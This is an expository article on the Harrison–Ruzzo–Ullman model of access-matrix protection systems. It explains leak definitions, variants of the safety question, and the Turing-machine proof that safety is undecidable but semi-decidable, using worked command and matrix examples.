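# Deciding whether access rights can spread: the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman undecidability result and the take-grant model

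## Access matrices, commands and the safety question

A protection system is a set of rules by which the users and programs of a computer system gain, pass on and lose rights to files, devices and one another. For example, an owner may share a file, an administrator may add an account, or a program may start a second program and give it some of its own permissions. Each step may be harmless by itself, but several together may give someone access that nobody meant to give. The safety question is whether, given the current rights and the rules for changing them, some sequence of permitted steps could ever give a user or program a particular right it should not have.

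*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every protection system. Two months later, *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presented the take-grant model, a narrow set of rules for which a fast algorithm exists. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) described the model as a response to the earlier, negative result.

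### The access matrix

Computers of the 1960s used many unrelated protection mechanisms at once, including privileged processor modes, memory bounds, file permissions and login passwords. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) looked for one abstract description that would fit nearly all of them and proposed a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, an active entity such as a user, process or agent that can hold rights. (Lampson called subjects "domains".) It has a column for each object, which is anything a subject can hold rights to. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject holds over the column's object, such as read, write and own.

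Every subject is also an object, with a column as well as a row, because one process can have power over another. In Lampson's sample matrix, domain 1 has the "control" right over domain 2, which lets it remove entries from domain 2's row.

Few systems store the access matrix as a full table, since most of its cells are empty. Some store it by rows, with a capability list for each subject that gives the objects it can reach and its rights over them. Others store it by columns, with an access control list for each object that gives who may do what to it. The matrix describes both arrangements, which record the same facts.

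Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. The owner of an object could add any right over that object to any row, and a subject could pass on a right it held if the right carried a mark called the copy flag. The flag was meant to let a domain stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away. Lampson left open whether an owner should be able to take rights back from others, but noted that most systems allowed it.

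Those rules are specific to one design. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman kept the matrix but replaced the fixed rules with a small notation in which a designer can write the rules of almost any system. This made the rules part of the problem's input, so it became possible to prove theorems about protection systems in general.

### Commands and primitive operations

In the HRU model, named after Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, a protection system consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. The model treats rights as names with no built-in meaning, so "read" matters only through the commands that test for it, enter it or delete it. The system's protection state at any moment, which the 1976 paper calls a configuration, has three parts, written (S, O, P). S contains the subjects that exist at that moment, O contains all the existing objects, subjects included, and P is the access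 matrix. The entry P[s, o] is the set of rights that subject s holds over object o.

A command is a rule for moving from one protection state to another. Its general form is

```
command NAME(X1, X2, ..., Xk)
    if    test 1 and test 2 and ... and test m
    then  operation 1
          operation 2
          ...
          operation n
end
```

The parameters X1 to Xk stand for subjects and objects, and actual names take their place when the command runs. Each test in the "if" part checks whether one right is present in one cell, and the body runs only if every test succeeds. The "if" part may be empty, and then no test can stop the body from running. A command cannot test whether a right is absent. It also cannot contain "or", but a designer can get the same effect by writing two commands with the same body and different tests.

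The body is a straight line of primitive operations, with no branches, loops or calls to other commands. Harrison and colleagues chose this bare form to keep unrestricted computing power out of the model. There are six primitive operations:

| Operation | Can run when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| enter r into (s, o) | s is a current subject and o a current object | adds r to the cell, if it is not already there |
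| delete r from (s, o) | s is a current subject and o a current object | removes r from the cell, if it is there |
| create subject s | no current object has the name s | adds an empty row and an empty column |
| create object o | no current object has the name o | adds an empty column |
| destroy subject s | s is a current subject | removes its row and column |
| destroy object o | o is a current object and not a subject | removes its column |

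A command takes effect as a whole or not at all. Suppose its body first destroys subject X and then enters a right into the row of Y. If somebody runs it with the same subject as both X and Y, the second step refers to a row that no longer exists, so the state does not change. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* compare this to a database transaction, where one failed step cancels the rest.

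### Sam, Joe and two files

The 1976 paper illustrates the model with what it describes as perhaps the simplest discipline for sharing. The subjects are processes, the other objects are files, and the rights are own, read, write and execute. A process may create a file and then owns it. The owner of a file may give any subject the right to read, write or execute it, and may take those rights away again. As commands, with "read" as the example:

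```
command CREATE(process, file)
    create object file
    enter own into (process, file)
end

command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end

command REMOVE_read(owner, exfriend, file)
    if own in (owner, file) and read in (exfriend, file)
    then delete read from (exfriend, file)
end
```

Parameters can stand for objects but not for rights, so the write and execute rights each need their own versions of the last two commands, which makes seven commands.

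At the start there are two processes, Sam and Joe, with no files and no rights over themselves or each other. A dash marks an empty cell:

| | Sam | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | – | – |
| **Joe** | – | – |

Sam now creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe execute the first and read the second. That takes four commands:

```
CREATE(Sam, Code)
CREATE(Sam, Data)
CONFER_execute(Sam, Joe, Code)
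CONFER_read(Sam, Joe, Data)
```

The first has no tests, so it can run at once. It adds an empty column for Code and then puts own into Sam's cell of that column. The second does the same for Data. The third tests whether Sam owns Code, finds the right there, and enters execute into Joe's cell; the fourth works in the same way on Data. The matrix afterwards is:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
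| **Sam** | – | – | own | own |
| **Joe** | – | – | execute | read |

Joe cannot pass his new rights on. Every CONFER command tests for own, and Joe owns nothing.

Some real systems are harder to express in this notation. In Unix, a file's owner can let everyone read it, but no single HRU command can add "read" to every row of the matrix, because a command has a fixed number of parameters while the number of subjects has no limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman solved this in their 1976 paper by treating each file f as a subject too and recording "anyone may read" in the file's own cell, (f, f). A user may then read the file if that entry is present, or if the user owns the file and the entry "owner may read" is present. They argued that with such devices the model could express almost every protection scheme proposed up to that time.

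### The same state as a graph

A protection state can also be drawn as a diagram. Each subject and each object is a point, and each non-empty cell is an arrow from the subject to the object, labelled with the rights in the cell. After Sam's four commands, the diagram has four points and four arrows. The arrows from Sam to Code and from Sam to Data are both labelled "own", the arrow from Joe to Code is labelled "execute", and the arrow from Joe to Data is labelled "read". Snyder draws subjects as filled circles and all other objects as empty ones, and the take-grant literature follows this convention.

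The matrix and the graph carry the same information, and each primitive operation on the matrix has a counterpart in the graph. Entering a right adds a label, and an arrow if there was none. Creating a subject or object adds a point with no arrows. Indirect access is easier to spot in the graph because it appears as a path. If Ann has power over Bob's process and that process can read a file, two arrows lead from Ann through the process to the file, whereas the matrix records the same two facts in different rows.

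### From looking up a right to predicting one

The HRU model doesn't fix the order in which commands run. Any command may run at any moment, with any names as its parameters, provided that its tests succeed and its operations can be carried out. Harrison and colleagues wanted this freedom because accesses and changes of privilege come in an unpredictable order in real systems. It also means that there is no need to model what subjects want. Whether Sam is careful, careless or has been tricked, his actions form a sequence of commands, and an analysis of safety has to cover all possible sequences.

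Whether Joe has the right to write to Data is therefore a separate question from whether he could ever get it. The first concerns only the present state, and a single cell of the matrix shows that he does not have the right. The second concerns every state the system could reach from the present one. Joe could get the right, because Sam can run CONFER_write(Sam, Joe, Data) as the next step.

One sequence of commands is enough to prove a yes of this kind, but proving a no means ruling out every possible sequence. With just Sam, Joe and the two files, Sam can turn read, write and execute on or off independently in four cells, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, reachable states before anyone creates another file. Each new file multiplies that number by at least 64. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman deliberately set no limit on new files in *On Protection in Operating Systems*, the conference version of their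 paper, because they thought a limit would trivialise the theory.

Checking states one by one would thus never finish, but a short argument is sometimes enough. For example, Joe can never own Data, because CREATE is the only command that enters own, it does so only for a file that does not yet exist, and no command in this system destroys files.

The answer is not always what the names of the rights suggest. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, describe a small system in which a subject, alice, owns a file, and an owner can grant others the right to read only if the owner already holds that right. In the starting state nobody holds read over anything, and no other command enters it, so nobody, including alice, can ever obtain it.

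Owners give rights away deliberately, so a definition of safety that ruled out all transfers would be useless. The 1976 paper requires only that a user who is about to give away a right be able to tell whether doing so could let the right spread further, to subjects who are truly unauthorised. Making that precise requires a definition of a leak. Roughly, a leak occurs when a right enters a cell that did not contain it just before.

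### Terms for the difficulty of a question

The arguments about Joe and alice each depended on noticing something about one particular set of commands. The theory of computation provides a few terms for asking whether a general method could replace such insight.

An algorithm is a procedure of exact steps that always finishes and gives an answer. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite number of internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. It can carry out any known algorithm. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The classic example is whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever enter a given final state. Individual questions in an undecidable class can still be easy, as the question about Joe and Data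 was.

Algorithms take far longer to answer some questions than others. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Linear time, in which doubling the input at most roughly doubles the work, is the best common case. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for all. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. It remained open after Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that result.

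Older texts, including the 1976 paper, add that an NP-complete problem almost certainly needs exponential time. That claim is out of date. Its modern version rests on the conjecture that testing whether a logical formula can be made true takes exponential time in the worst case, which is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The practical difficulty remains, because the new algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory, as Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

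PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. An access matrix to which nobody can add subjects or objects illustrates the difference between time and memory. Sam's twelve switches produce 4,096 states to search, but storing one state takes only twelve bits.

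## What counts as a leak of a right

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman first defined what it means for a command to leak a right from a given state. They then called a system safe for that right if it can never reach a state from which some command leaks it.

In the definition by Harrison and colleagues, a command leaks a right r from a protection state Q if there is a choice of names for its parameters such that

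1. all the command's tests succeed in Q, and
2. when its primitive operations run in order, one of them enters r into a cell that did not contain r just before that operation.

A starting state is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands, possibly empty, leads from it to a state from which some command leaks r. Otherwise it is safe for r. Checking whether a given command leaks r from a given state is easy.

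By this definition, the system of Sam and Joe is unsafe for all four of its rights. CREATE(Sam, Code) puts own into a new cell, so it leaks own, and CONFER_read(Sam, Joe, Code) then leaks read. Neither leak is a fault. The 1976 paper stresses that leaks are not necessarily bad, since any interesting system has commands that enter rights into cells. A leak is a problem only if someone hoped the right would not spread and the leak is still possible when the subjects entitled to spread it are excluded.

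The definition also covers rights that disappear again at once. One of the paper's examples is an "indirect" read, in which a subject with the iread right over a second subject may read whatever the second subject may read:

```
command IREAD(s1, s2, o)
    if    read in (s2, o) and iread in (s1, s2)
    then  enter read into (s1, o)
          delete read from (s1, o)
end
```

If s1 could not read o beforehand, this command leaks read even though it leaves the matrix unchanged. The model represents changes of rights but not the movement of data. In a real system, the read procedure would copy data out of the file between the two operations, and the momentary right marks that point. In the conference version of the paper, Harrison and colleagues compared such a command to a "neat burglar" who removes the traces at the end.

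A command can leak a right without finishing. The earlier example, a command that destroys subject X and then enters a right (here r2) into the row of Y, can be changed to enter r1 into (X, X) first. If this is the system's only command, and the system contains one subject, with no rights, and no other objects, then X and Y must be the same subject and the command always fails. The 1976 paper still classes this state as unsafe for r1, because the first operation enters it, but the state is safe for r2, because the command fails before entering it.

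### Removing trusted subjects

Suppose Sam owns Data, is about to let Joe read it, and wants to know whether Joe could pass the right on. Sam can't find out by putting read into Joe's cell and testing whether the resulting state is safe for read. That state would be unsafe whatever Joe could do, because Sam, as owner, could give the right to anyone himself.

Harrison and colleagues therefore proposed deleting Sam from the matrix before testing whether the right can leak. They also proposed deleting any other "reliable" subjects who could grant the right but whom Sam trusts not to. They wrote that only this form of the test shows whether it is safe to grant a right.

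With Sam deleted, the answer is still "unsafe", because Joe can create a file and give himself the right to read it. Sam therefore has to ask only about Data. In the matrix without Sam, nobody owns Data or can come to own it, so no command can enter read in Data's column, and Joe cannot pass the right on.

Deleting a subject stops it from granting rights. But as Li, Mitchell and Winsborough pointed out in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, it also disables every command that tests for a right in that subject's row or column, and an untrusted subject may be able to run some of those commands. Suppose, for example, that Sam can read a payroll file and Joe holds iread over Sam. Joe can run IREAD(Joe, Sam, Payroll) and read the file without Sam doing anything. If an analyst deletes Sam because he is trustworthy, the test for read in Sam's row can no longer succeed, and the analysis wrongly reports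 that the payroll file is safe from Joe.

For this reason, Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call the 1976 treatment of trusted subjects incorrect. They keep trusted subjects and all their rights in the matrix, and exclude only the changes that those subjects would initiate. An analyst must then know who runs each command, and the HRU notation does not record this. In the system that Li and Tripunitara analyse, the first parameter of every command is the subject that initiates it. The result still depends on which subjects are trusted, since the analysis ignores anything they might do by mistake. The take-grant literature has a related notion, theft, in which a subject obtains a right without help from the right's owner.

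### Losing a right and regaining it

The 1976 paper also describes the safety question informally, as whether a right can enter a place in the matrix where it "did not exist before". Tripunitara and Li noticed that "before" can mean two things, and that the answer can depend on which meaning is used. They described the problem in a technical report and in a 2013 journal version.

"Before" can mean just before the step that enters the right, as in the formal definition. A system is leak-safe for r if no possible sequence of commands ever enters r into a cell that lacks it at that moment. "Before" can also mean in the starting state. A system is simple-safe for r if it can never reach a state where r is in a cell that lacked r, or did not exist, at the start.

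Their example has one subject, s, and one right, r, which s holds over itself. There are two commands, neither of which has any tests:

```
command enterRight(p)
    enter r into (p, p)
end

command removeRight(p)
    delete r from (p, p)
end
```

At the start, enterRight(s) leaks nothing because r is already in the cell. But if somebody runs removeRight(s) first, enterRight(s) then puts r into a cell that lacked it just before, so the system is leak-unsafe.

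It is also simple-safe. Neither command creates anything, so the matrix always has just one cell, which contained r at the start. Therefore s never holds a right that it did not hold at the start.

Every simple-unsafe system is leak-unsafe, since a right cannot appear in a new place unless some step puts it there. But a system can be leak-unsafe without being simple-unsafe if its only leaks occur when a subject regains a lost right, when a command enters a right and deletes it again, or when a command enters a right and then fails.

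An owner who has revoked a subject's right will want to know whether the subject could get it back. This is a question of simple-safety if the owner takes the state after the revocation as the starting state. If the single cell in the example is empty at the start, the same two commands make the system simple-unsafe.

Tripunitara and Li argue that simple-safety is the more sensible definition and most likely the one Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman intended. Part of their evidence is the 1976 proof about mono-operational systems, in which each command makes exactly one change. The proof assumes that deletions never matter, which is true for simple-safety but not for leak-safety, as the example shows. Tripunitara and Li also supplied a corrected proof. They add that later work on safety, by Sandhu, Ammann and others, uses simple-safety.

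They also object that the momentary rights counted under leak-safety can matter only if a subject can use them while the command is still running. If a later operation fails, the system has to restore the old matrix, but it is unclear whether it should also undo what the subject wrote to a file in the meantime. Tripunitara and Li knew of no access control system that worked like this.

The evidence about what Harrison and colleagues intended in the 1976 paper is mixed. They state explicitly that a momentary right counts as a leak, and in the conference version they explain that they wrote IREAD, and a similar READ command for Unix, to make that point. But they seem to have overlooked the case of a regained right, since their proof is wrong in that case.

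Simple-safety also has a drawback, because it ignores rights that exist only while a command runs. The Unix READ command enters the read right and deletes it in the same body, so the right is never in the matrix between commands. The system is therefore simple-safe for read, no matter who can read which files. To detect such access using simple-safety, the designer would have to split READ into two commands, one that enters the right and one that deletes it.

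### Six versions of the question

Sam's question about Joe only made sense once it was limited to one file. Tripunitara and Li therefore distinguish three scopes for each definition, which makes six versions of safety:

| Where r might appear | Leak version | Simple version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| in any cell | (r)-leak-safety | (r)-simple-safety | Could read spread at all? |
| in the column of a given object | (o, r)-leak-safety | (o, r)-simple-safety | Could read over Data spread? |
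| in the cell of a given subject and object | (s, o, r)-leak-safety | (s, o, r)-simple-safety | Could Joe get write over Data? |

Li and colleagues use "simple safety" without a prefix to mean the version in the bottom row, which is whether a particular subject, presumably an untrusted one, could ever have access to a given resource. This version is also the closest to the everyday question of who could access what.

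The 1976 paper formally defines only (r)-leak-safety. It mentions the version for a given object as another common notion of safety and argues that the general definition can simulate it. To find out whether r can leak to Data, the analyst adds two new rights, which can be called mark and alarm, puts mark into the cell (Data, Data), and adds one command:

```
command DUMMY(s, o)
    if    r in (s, o) and mark in (o, o)
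    then  enter alarm into (o, o)
end
```

Only Data carries the mark, so alarm can appear only if some subject has r over Data. The paper concludes that alarm can leak to some cell exactly when r can leak to Data.

Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this argument. One is that an ordinary file has a column in the matrix but no row, so there is no cell (Data, Data) for the mark. Another is that if Joe can read Data at the start, DUMMY(Joe, Data) can run immediately, and the test reports a leak even if read can never spread any further. The test can also miss a real leak if the only one comes from a command like IREAD, which deletes the right before it ends, because DUMMY has no chance to run while the right is there.

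The remaining flaws involve objects that do not exist at the start and objects that one command destroys and another re-creates without the mark. Both cases can occur with configuration files, which programs often look up by a fixed name and create if they are missing.

Tripunitara and Li say that simple-safety makes three of the five flaws irrelevant, including the ones about existing rights and momentary rights, and they count this in its favour. They are right about momentary rights, which simple-safety ignores, but not about rights that a subject holds from the start. DUMMY(Joe, Data) can still run immediately and enter an alarm that was not in the starting state, although nobody has gained any access to Data.

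### The direction of the reduction

Even a flawless version of this mapping would not show whether the question about a given object is decidable. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any method for solving B into a method for solving A. The 1976 mapping is meant to reduce the question about one object to the question about any cell, which Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved undecidable by having a protection system simulate a Turing machine. Because no method solves the question about any cell in general, the reduction provides no method for the question about one object, which could still be easy, hard or undecidable.

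One way to prove that the question about a given object is undecidable is to reduce the question about any cell to it. If such a reduction exists, an algorithm that decides whether a right can leak to a given object could also decide whether it can leak into any cell. No algorithm can decide the question about any cell, so the question about one object must be undecidable too.

Tripunitara and Li gave such a reduction. To find out whether r can leak anywhere, it is enough to check whether r can leak to each object in the starting state and to one name not yet in use. If every answer is "safe", r cannot leak at all. With Sam, Joe, Code and Data in the matrix, that takes five checks.

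A single unused name can stand for everything subjects might later create, because commands work the same way whichever new name is used. If some sequence of commands creates an object called Report and leaks r to it, the same sequence works if the object is called Memo. The reduction also does not change the commands, so it applies within restricted classes of system, such as those whose commands each test for at most one right.

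The simple versions are also undecidable. Several earlier papers had claimed this for (r)-simple-safety and (s, o, r)-simple-safety, but Tripunitara and Li knew of no published proof. They observed that the 1976 proof, after a minor correction, works for (r)-simple-safety because the right is nowhere in the matrix at the start and the proof does not depend on momentary rights or on regaining a lost one. They then extended the result to a given object by asking about each object in turn, and to a given cell by asking about each subject in turn.

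Five of the six versions are therefore provably undecidable. Tripunitara and Li state no theorem for the sixth, (s, o, r)-leak-safety, but the same argument appears to cover it, using one question for each subject and one or two stand-ins for new subjects.

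## Why no algorithm decides safety for every protection system

These undecidability results all rest on one theorem, which Harrison and colleagues proved by translating Turing machines into protection systems. They showed how to write a set of commands and a starting matrix for any Turing machine so that a particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

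### Halting on a blank tape

The Turing machines in the proof have tape cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all of them blank at the start. The machine begins in state q0 with its head on cell 1 and then follows its table of rules. For example, the rule

δ(q, X) = (p, Y, R)

applies when the machine is in state q and the head is on a cell that holds X. The machine replaces X with Y, moves its head one cell to the right and enters state p. With L in place of R, the head moves left. The table has at most one rule for each pair of state and symbol, so the machine never has a choice. It halts when it enters the final state, qf.

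No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. So when D receives its own text, it runs forever if H's output was that it would stop, and stops if H's output was that it would not. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

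The question stays undecidable even if every machine has to start on a blank tape (*Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars*, 2019). For any machine and input, one can build a second machine that writes the input on a blank tape and then behaves like the original. A test that worked for blank tapes would therefore work for all inputs.

The proof also assumes that the head never moves left from cell 1. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, explains that this assumption does not weaken the result, because the leftmost cell can hold a special marker, with an extra rule for each state that sends the head back to the right whenever it lands there.

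### A tape made of subjects

The protection system has one subject for each tape cell that the head has visited. Its rights are the machine's states, its tape symbols and two extra rights, own and end. The matrix records the machine's situation as follows:

- If cell i holds the symbol X, subject sᵢ has the right X over itself.
- If the head is on cell i and the machine is in state q, sᵢ also has the right q over itself.
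- Each subject owns the subject for the next cell.
- The subject for the last visited cell has the right end over itself.

For example, suppose the first four cells hold A, B, C and D, and the machine is in state q with its head on the third. The matrix is then:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | A | own | – | – |
| **s2** | – | B | own | – |
| **s3** | – | – | C, q | own |
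| **s4** | – | – | – | D, end |

The tape runs down the diagonal of the matrix. Rothstein's lecture instead writes it along one row, as a list of one subject's rights over a series of objects, but his commands refer to object n and its neighbours n − 1 and n + 1, and HRU commands cannot do arithmetic on names. In the textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982), Denning points out that the subjects in a matrix have no built-in order, so they can be put in sequence only by giving each one a right over the next.

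Commands cannot test for the absence of a right, so no command could check that s4 owns no other subject. The right *end* is included so that a command can check whether s4 has it instead.

### Commands for the machine's moves

Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands. In the templates below, q, X, p and Y stand for the particular states and symbols in the rule, and only the names in brackets after the command's name are parameters. A rule δ(q, X) = (p, Y, L) becomes:

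```
command LEFT(s, next)
    if    own in (s, next) and q in (next, next) and X in (next, next)
    then  delete q from (next, next)
          delete X from (next, next)
          enter p into (s, s)
          enter Y into (next, next)
end
```

The head is on the cell for "next", and the command tests for own to find the cell to its left. The command then changes the symbol and puts the new state on the left-hand cell.

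A rule that moves right, δ(q, X) = (p, Y, R), needs two commands, because the head may be moving to a cell it has visited before or to a new one. If the next cell already has a subject, this command applies, with "here" standing for the subject under the head:

```
command RIGHT(here, next)
    if    own in (here, next) and q in (here, here) and X in (here, here)
    then  delete q from (here, here)
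          delete X from (here, here)
          enter p into (next, next)
          enter Y into (here, here)
end
```

If the head is on the last visited cell, the system must first create a subject for the next one:

```
command EXTEND(here, new)
    if    end in (here, here) and q in (here, here) and X in (here, here)
    then  delete q from (here, here)
          delete X from (here, here)
          create subject new
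          enter blank into (new, new)
          enter p into (new, new)
          enter Y into (here, here)
          delete end from (here, here)
          enter end into (new, new)
          enter own into (here, new)
end
```

The last operation links the new cell to the tape. Harrison and colleagues left it out of the conference version of their paper, so the head could not move back from a new cell. The 1976 paper includes it.

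### A machine with two steps

Take a machine with just two rules:

- δ(q0, blank) = (q1, 1, R): from q0 on a blank, write 1, move right and enter q1.
- δ(q1, blank) = (qf, 1, L): from q1 on a blank, write 1, move left and enter qf.

The protection system has seven rights: q0, q1, qf, blank, 1, own and end. The rule for q0 gives a RIGHT command and an EXTEND command, and the rule for q1 gives a LEFT command. The starting matrix has a single subject and a single cell:

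| | s1 |
|---|---|
| **s1** | q0, blank, end |

RIGHT cannot run, because nobody owns anything. LEFT cannot run for the same reason, and also because nobody has q1. EXTEND can run, because s1 has end, q0 and blank over itself. Somebody runs EXTEND(s1, s2), and its nine operations change the matrix one by one:

| Operation | (s1, s1) | (s1, s2) | (s2, s2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the command | q0, blank, end | no such cell | no such cell |
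| delete q0 from (s1, s1) | blank, end | no such cell | no such cell |
| delete blank from (s1, s1) | end | no such cell | no such cell |
| create subject s2 | end | – | – |
| enter blank into (s2, s2) | end | – | blank |
| enter q1 into (s2, s2) | end | – | q1, blank |
| enter 1 into (s1, s1) | 1, end | – | q1, blank |
| delete end from (s1, s1) | 1 | – | q1, blank |
| enter end into (s2, s2) | 1 | – | q1, blank, end |
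| enter own into (s1, s2) | 1 | own | q1, blank, end |

The matrix now shows a 1 in the first cell and the head on a blank second cell, in state q1:

| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1 | own |
| **s2** | – | q1, blank, end |

EXTEND and RIGHT both test for q0, which is no longer in the matrix, so neither can run. LEFT(s1, s2) can, because s1 owns s2, and s2 has q1 and blank over itself. The command deletes q1 and blank from (s2, s2), enters qf into (s1, s1) and enters 1 into (s2, s2):

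| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1, qf | own |
| **s2** | – | 1, end |

The right qf has entered a cell that did not contain it. This is a leak, so the starting state is unsafe for qf. The machine halts at the same step, with two 1s on its tape and its head on the first. No command tests for qf, so no more commands can run.

### Why a leak means that the machine halts

The HRU model lets anyone run any command at any moment, whereas a Turing machine follows a fixed course. The translation works only if this freedom makes no difference. In every state that the system can reach from the starting matrix:

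- Exactly one cell of the matrix contains a machine state, because every command deletes one state and enters one.
- Each subject has exactly one tape symbol over itself, because every command that deletes a symbol enters another in the same place, and a new subject starts with a blank.
- Only the most recently created subject has end, because EXTEND moves that right to each new subject.
- The subjects form a single chain, in which each owns only the next. EXTEND is the only command that enters own, and it removes end from the subject that becomes an owner, which can therefore never extend the tape again.

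The head's position, the state and the symbol select at most one rule of the machine. If the rule moves left, only its LEFT command can run, and its parameters must be the subject under the head and that subject's only owner. If the rule moves right, RIGHT can run only when the subject under the head owns another subject, and EXTEND only when it has the end right. No subject meets both conditions. Exactly one command can therefore run at each step until the machine halts or has no rule to follow. Users can still choose the name of a new subject, but no command's tests depend on names.

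Each command that runs therefore carries out the machine's next step, so some sequence of commands enters the right qf into the matrix if and only if the machine reaches state qf.

A command that fails halfway cannot leak qf either, even though the 1976 definition counts rights entered by failing commands. The only operation in the templates that can fail is creating a subject whose name is already in use, and this operation comes before EXTEND enters the new state.

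Tripunitara and Li fixed a small gap in the proof. If the machine's initial state is also its final state, the machine halts at once, but nothing leaks, because qf is in the matrix from the start and no command runs. The protection system is then safe even though the machine halts. Their fix is to check for this case first, answer "halts" if it occurs, and build the protection system only for the other machines.

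With that repair, a safety algorithm would decide the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Such an algorithm would have to settle, for example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A Turing machine can check these numbers in turn and halt if it finds a counterexample, and the corresponding protection system is safe for qf exactly if the conjecture is true. The algorithm would have to settle every other mathematical question of this form too.

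### One fixed set of commands

The theorem alone does not rule out a separate safety algorithm for each protection system, tailored to its commands. Harrison and colleagues used a universal Turing machine to show that at least one system has no such algorithm.

A universal machine can imitate any other machine. Its tape starts with a coded description of that machine and its input. The universal machine's table of rules is fixed, so the translation gives a fixed set of rights and commands. The coded description goes into the starting matrix as a longer chain of subjects with the appropriate symbols. Whether qf can leak from a given starting matrix then depends on whether the imitated machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all starting matrices.

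Safety is therefore undecidable for at least one protection system, even if an analyst knows all its commands in advance and has unlimited time to study them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman concluded in 1976 that no collection of algorithms, not even an infinite one, can decide safety for all protection systems.

The undecidability result concerns infinitely many questions. A single system in a single starting state is either safe or unsafe for a given right, so either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" decides that case correctly, and the difficulty is knowing which one.

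The same translation produces systems whose safety can be decided, but only extremely slowly. However high a limit we set on computing time, some computable problems exceed it, and Harrison and colleagues note that there must be protection systems whose safety is just as hard to decide.

### Confirming a leak and ruling one out

It is easier to show that a system is unsafe than to show that it is safe. To look for a leak, an analyst can try every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on. Each stage is finite, because there are finitely many commands and existing names to use as parameters, and it doesn't matter which unused names new subjects receive. If a right can leak, the search eventually finds a sequence that leaks it, and anyone can check the result by running those commands.

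If the right cannot leak, the search may go on forever. No computable formula gives, for every system and starting state, a number of steps within which any possible leak must occur, so the analyst has no general rule for when to stop. If such a formula existed, searching for that many steps would decide safety, which is impossible.

Problems of this kind are semi-decidable, which means that a procedure can always confirm a "yes" but may never finish when the answer is "no". Here, "yes" means that the system is unsafe. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses the notation of logic, in which "this system is unsafe" is a Σ₁ statement, which one instance can prove, and "this system is safe" is a Π₁ statement, which no single instance can prove.

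A program can list all unsafe systems, but it has to avoid getting stuck on a safe one. UC Davis' *Example Homework Answer* (2025) gives a worked proof in terms of Turing machines. The program runs step 1 of the first machine, then step 2 of the first and step 1 of the second, then step 3 of the first, step 2 of the second and step 1 of the third, and so on. Every machine that halts eventually gets enough steps to do so, and the program then adds it to the list.

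No program can list all safe systems the way a program can list all unsafe ones. If one could, an analyst could decide whether a given system is safe by running both programs side by side and waiting for the system to appear in one of the lists. Denning concludes that any procedure claimed to decide safety must either give some wrong answers or run forever on some systems.

Engle, Whalen and Bishop (2008), in *Modeling Computer Insecurity*, found the same pattern in a general model of computer security based on the universal Turing machine. A procedure can recognise insecure machines, but no procedure can list all the secure ones. An algorithm can decide whether a machine's current configuration is secure.

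Some analysis tools therefore search only for leaks. In *Efficient Heuristic Safety Analysis of Core-based Security Policies*, Amthor (2017) accepted that confirming safety is impossible for unrestricted HRU models and used an algorithm called DEPSEARCH to look for a sequence of commands that leaks a chosen right. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, can make the search quicker, but finding no leak so far does not prove the system safe.

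Particular systems can be proved safe, as the short argument about Joe and the right to own Data showed, but no formal theory whose proofs a program can check proves the safety of all safe systems and of no others. *Proving Protection Systems Safe* (Denning, Denning and colleagues, 1976) examines whether such a theory is possible, and Denning's textbook sets out the results. If a program can check a theory's proofs, a program can also list everything the theory proves. Such a theory would therefore let a program list all the safe systems, which is impossible.

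They also showed how to construct, for any such theory, a protection system whose commands simulate a search through all the theory's proofs for a proof that this very system is safe. If the search finds one, the system leaks. If the theory is sound, meaning here that it never proves an unsafe system safe, the search can never succeed, because the theory would then have proved a leaking system safe. The system is therefore safe, but the theory cannot prove it. Adding the system's safety as a new axiom settles this case, but the same construction then gives another safe system that the enlarged theory cannot prove safe.

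### The ingredients of the proof

Nobody would protect files with a system like this. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), citing a security textbook by Matt Bishop, calls the construction deliberately artificial. But its components are more ordinary.

The proof relies partly on unlimited creation of subjects and objects, which provides the Turing machine's endless tape. Without it, the access matrix could take only finitely many forms, and a search through all of them would eventually end.

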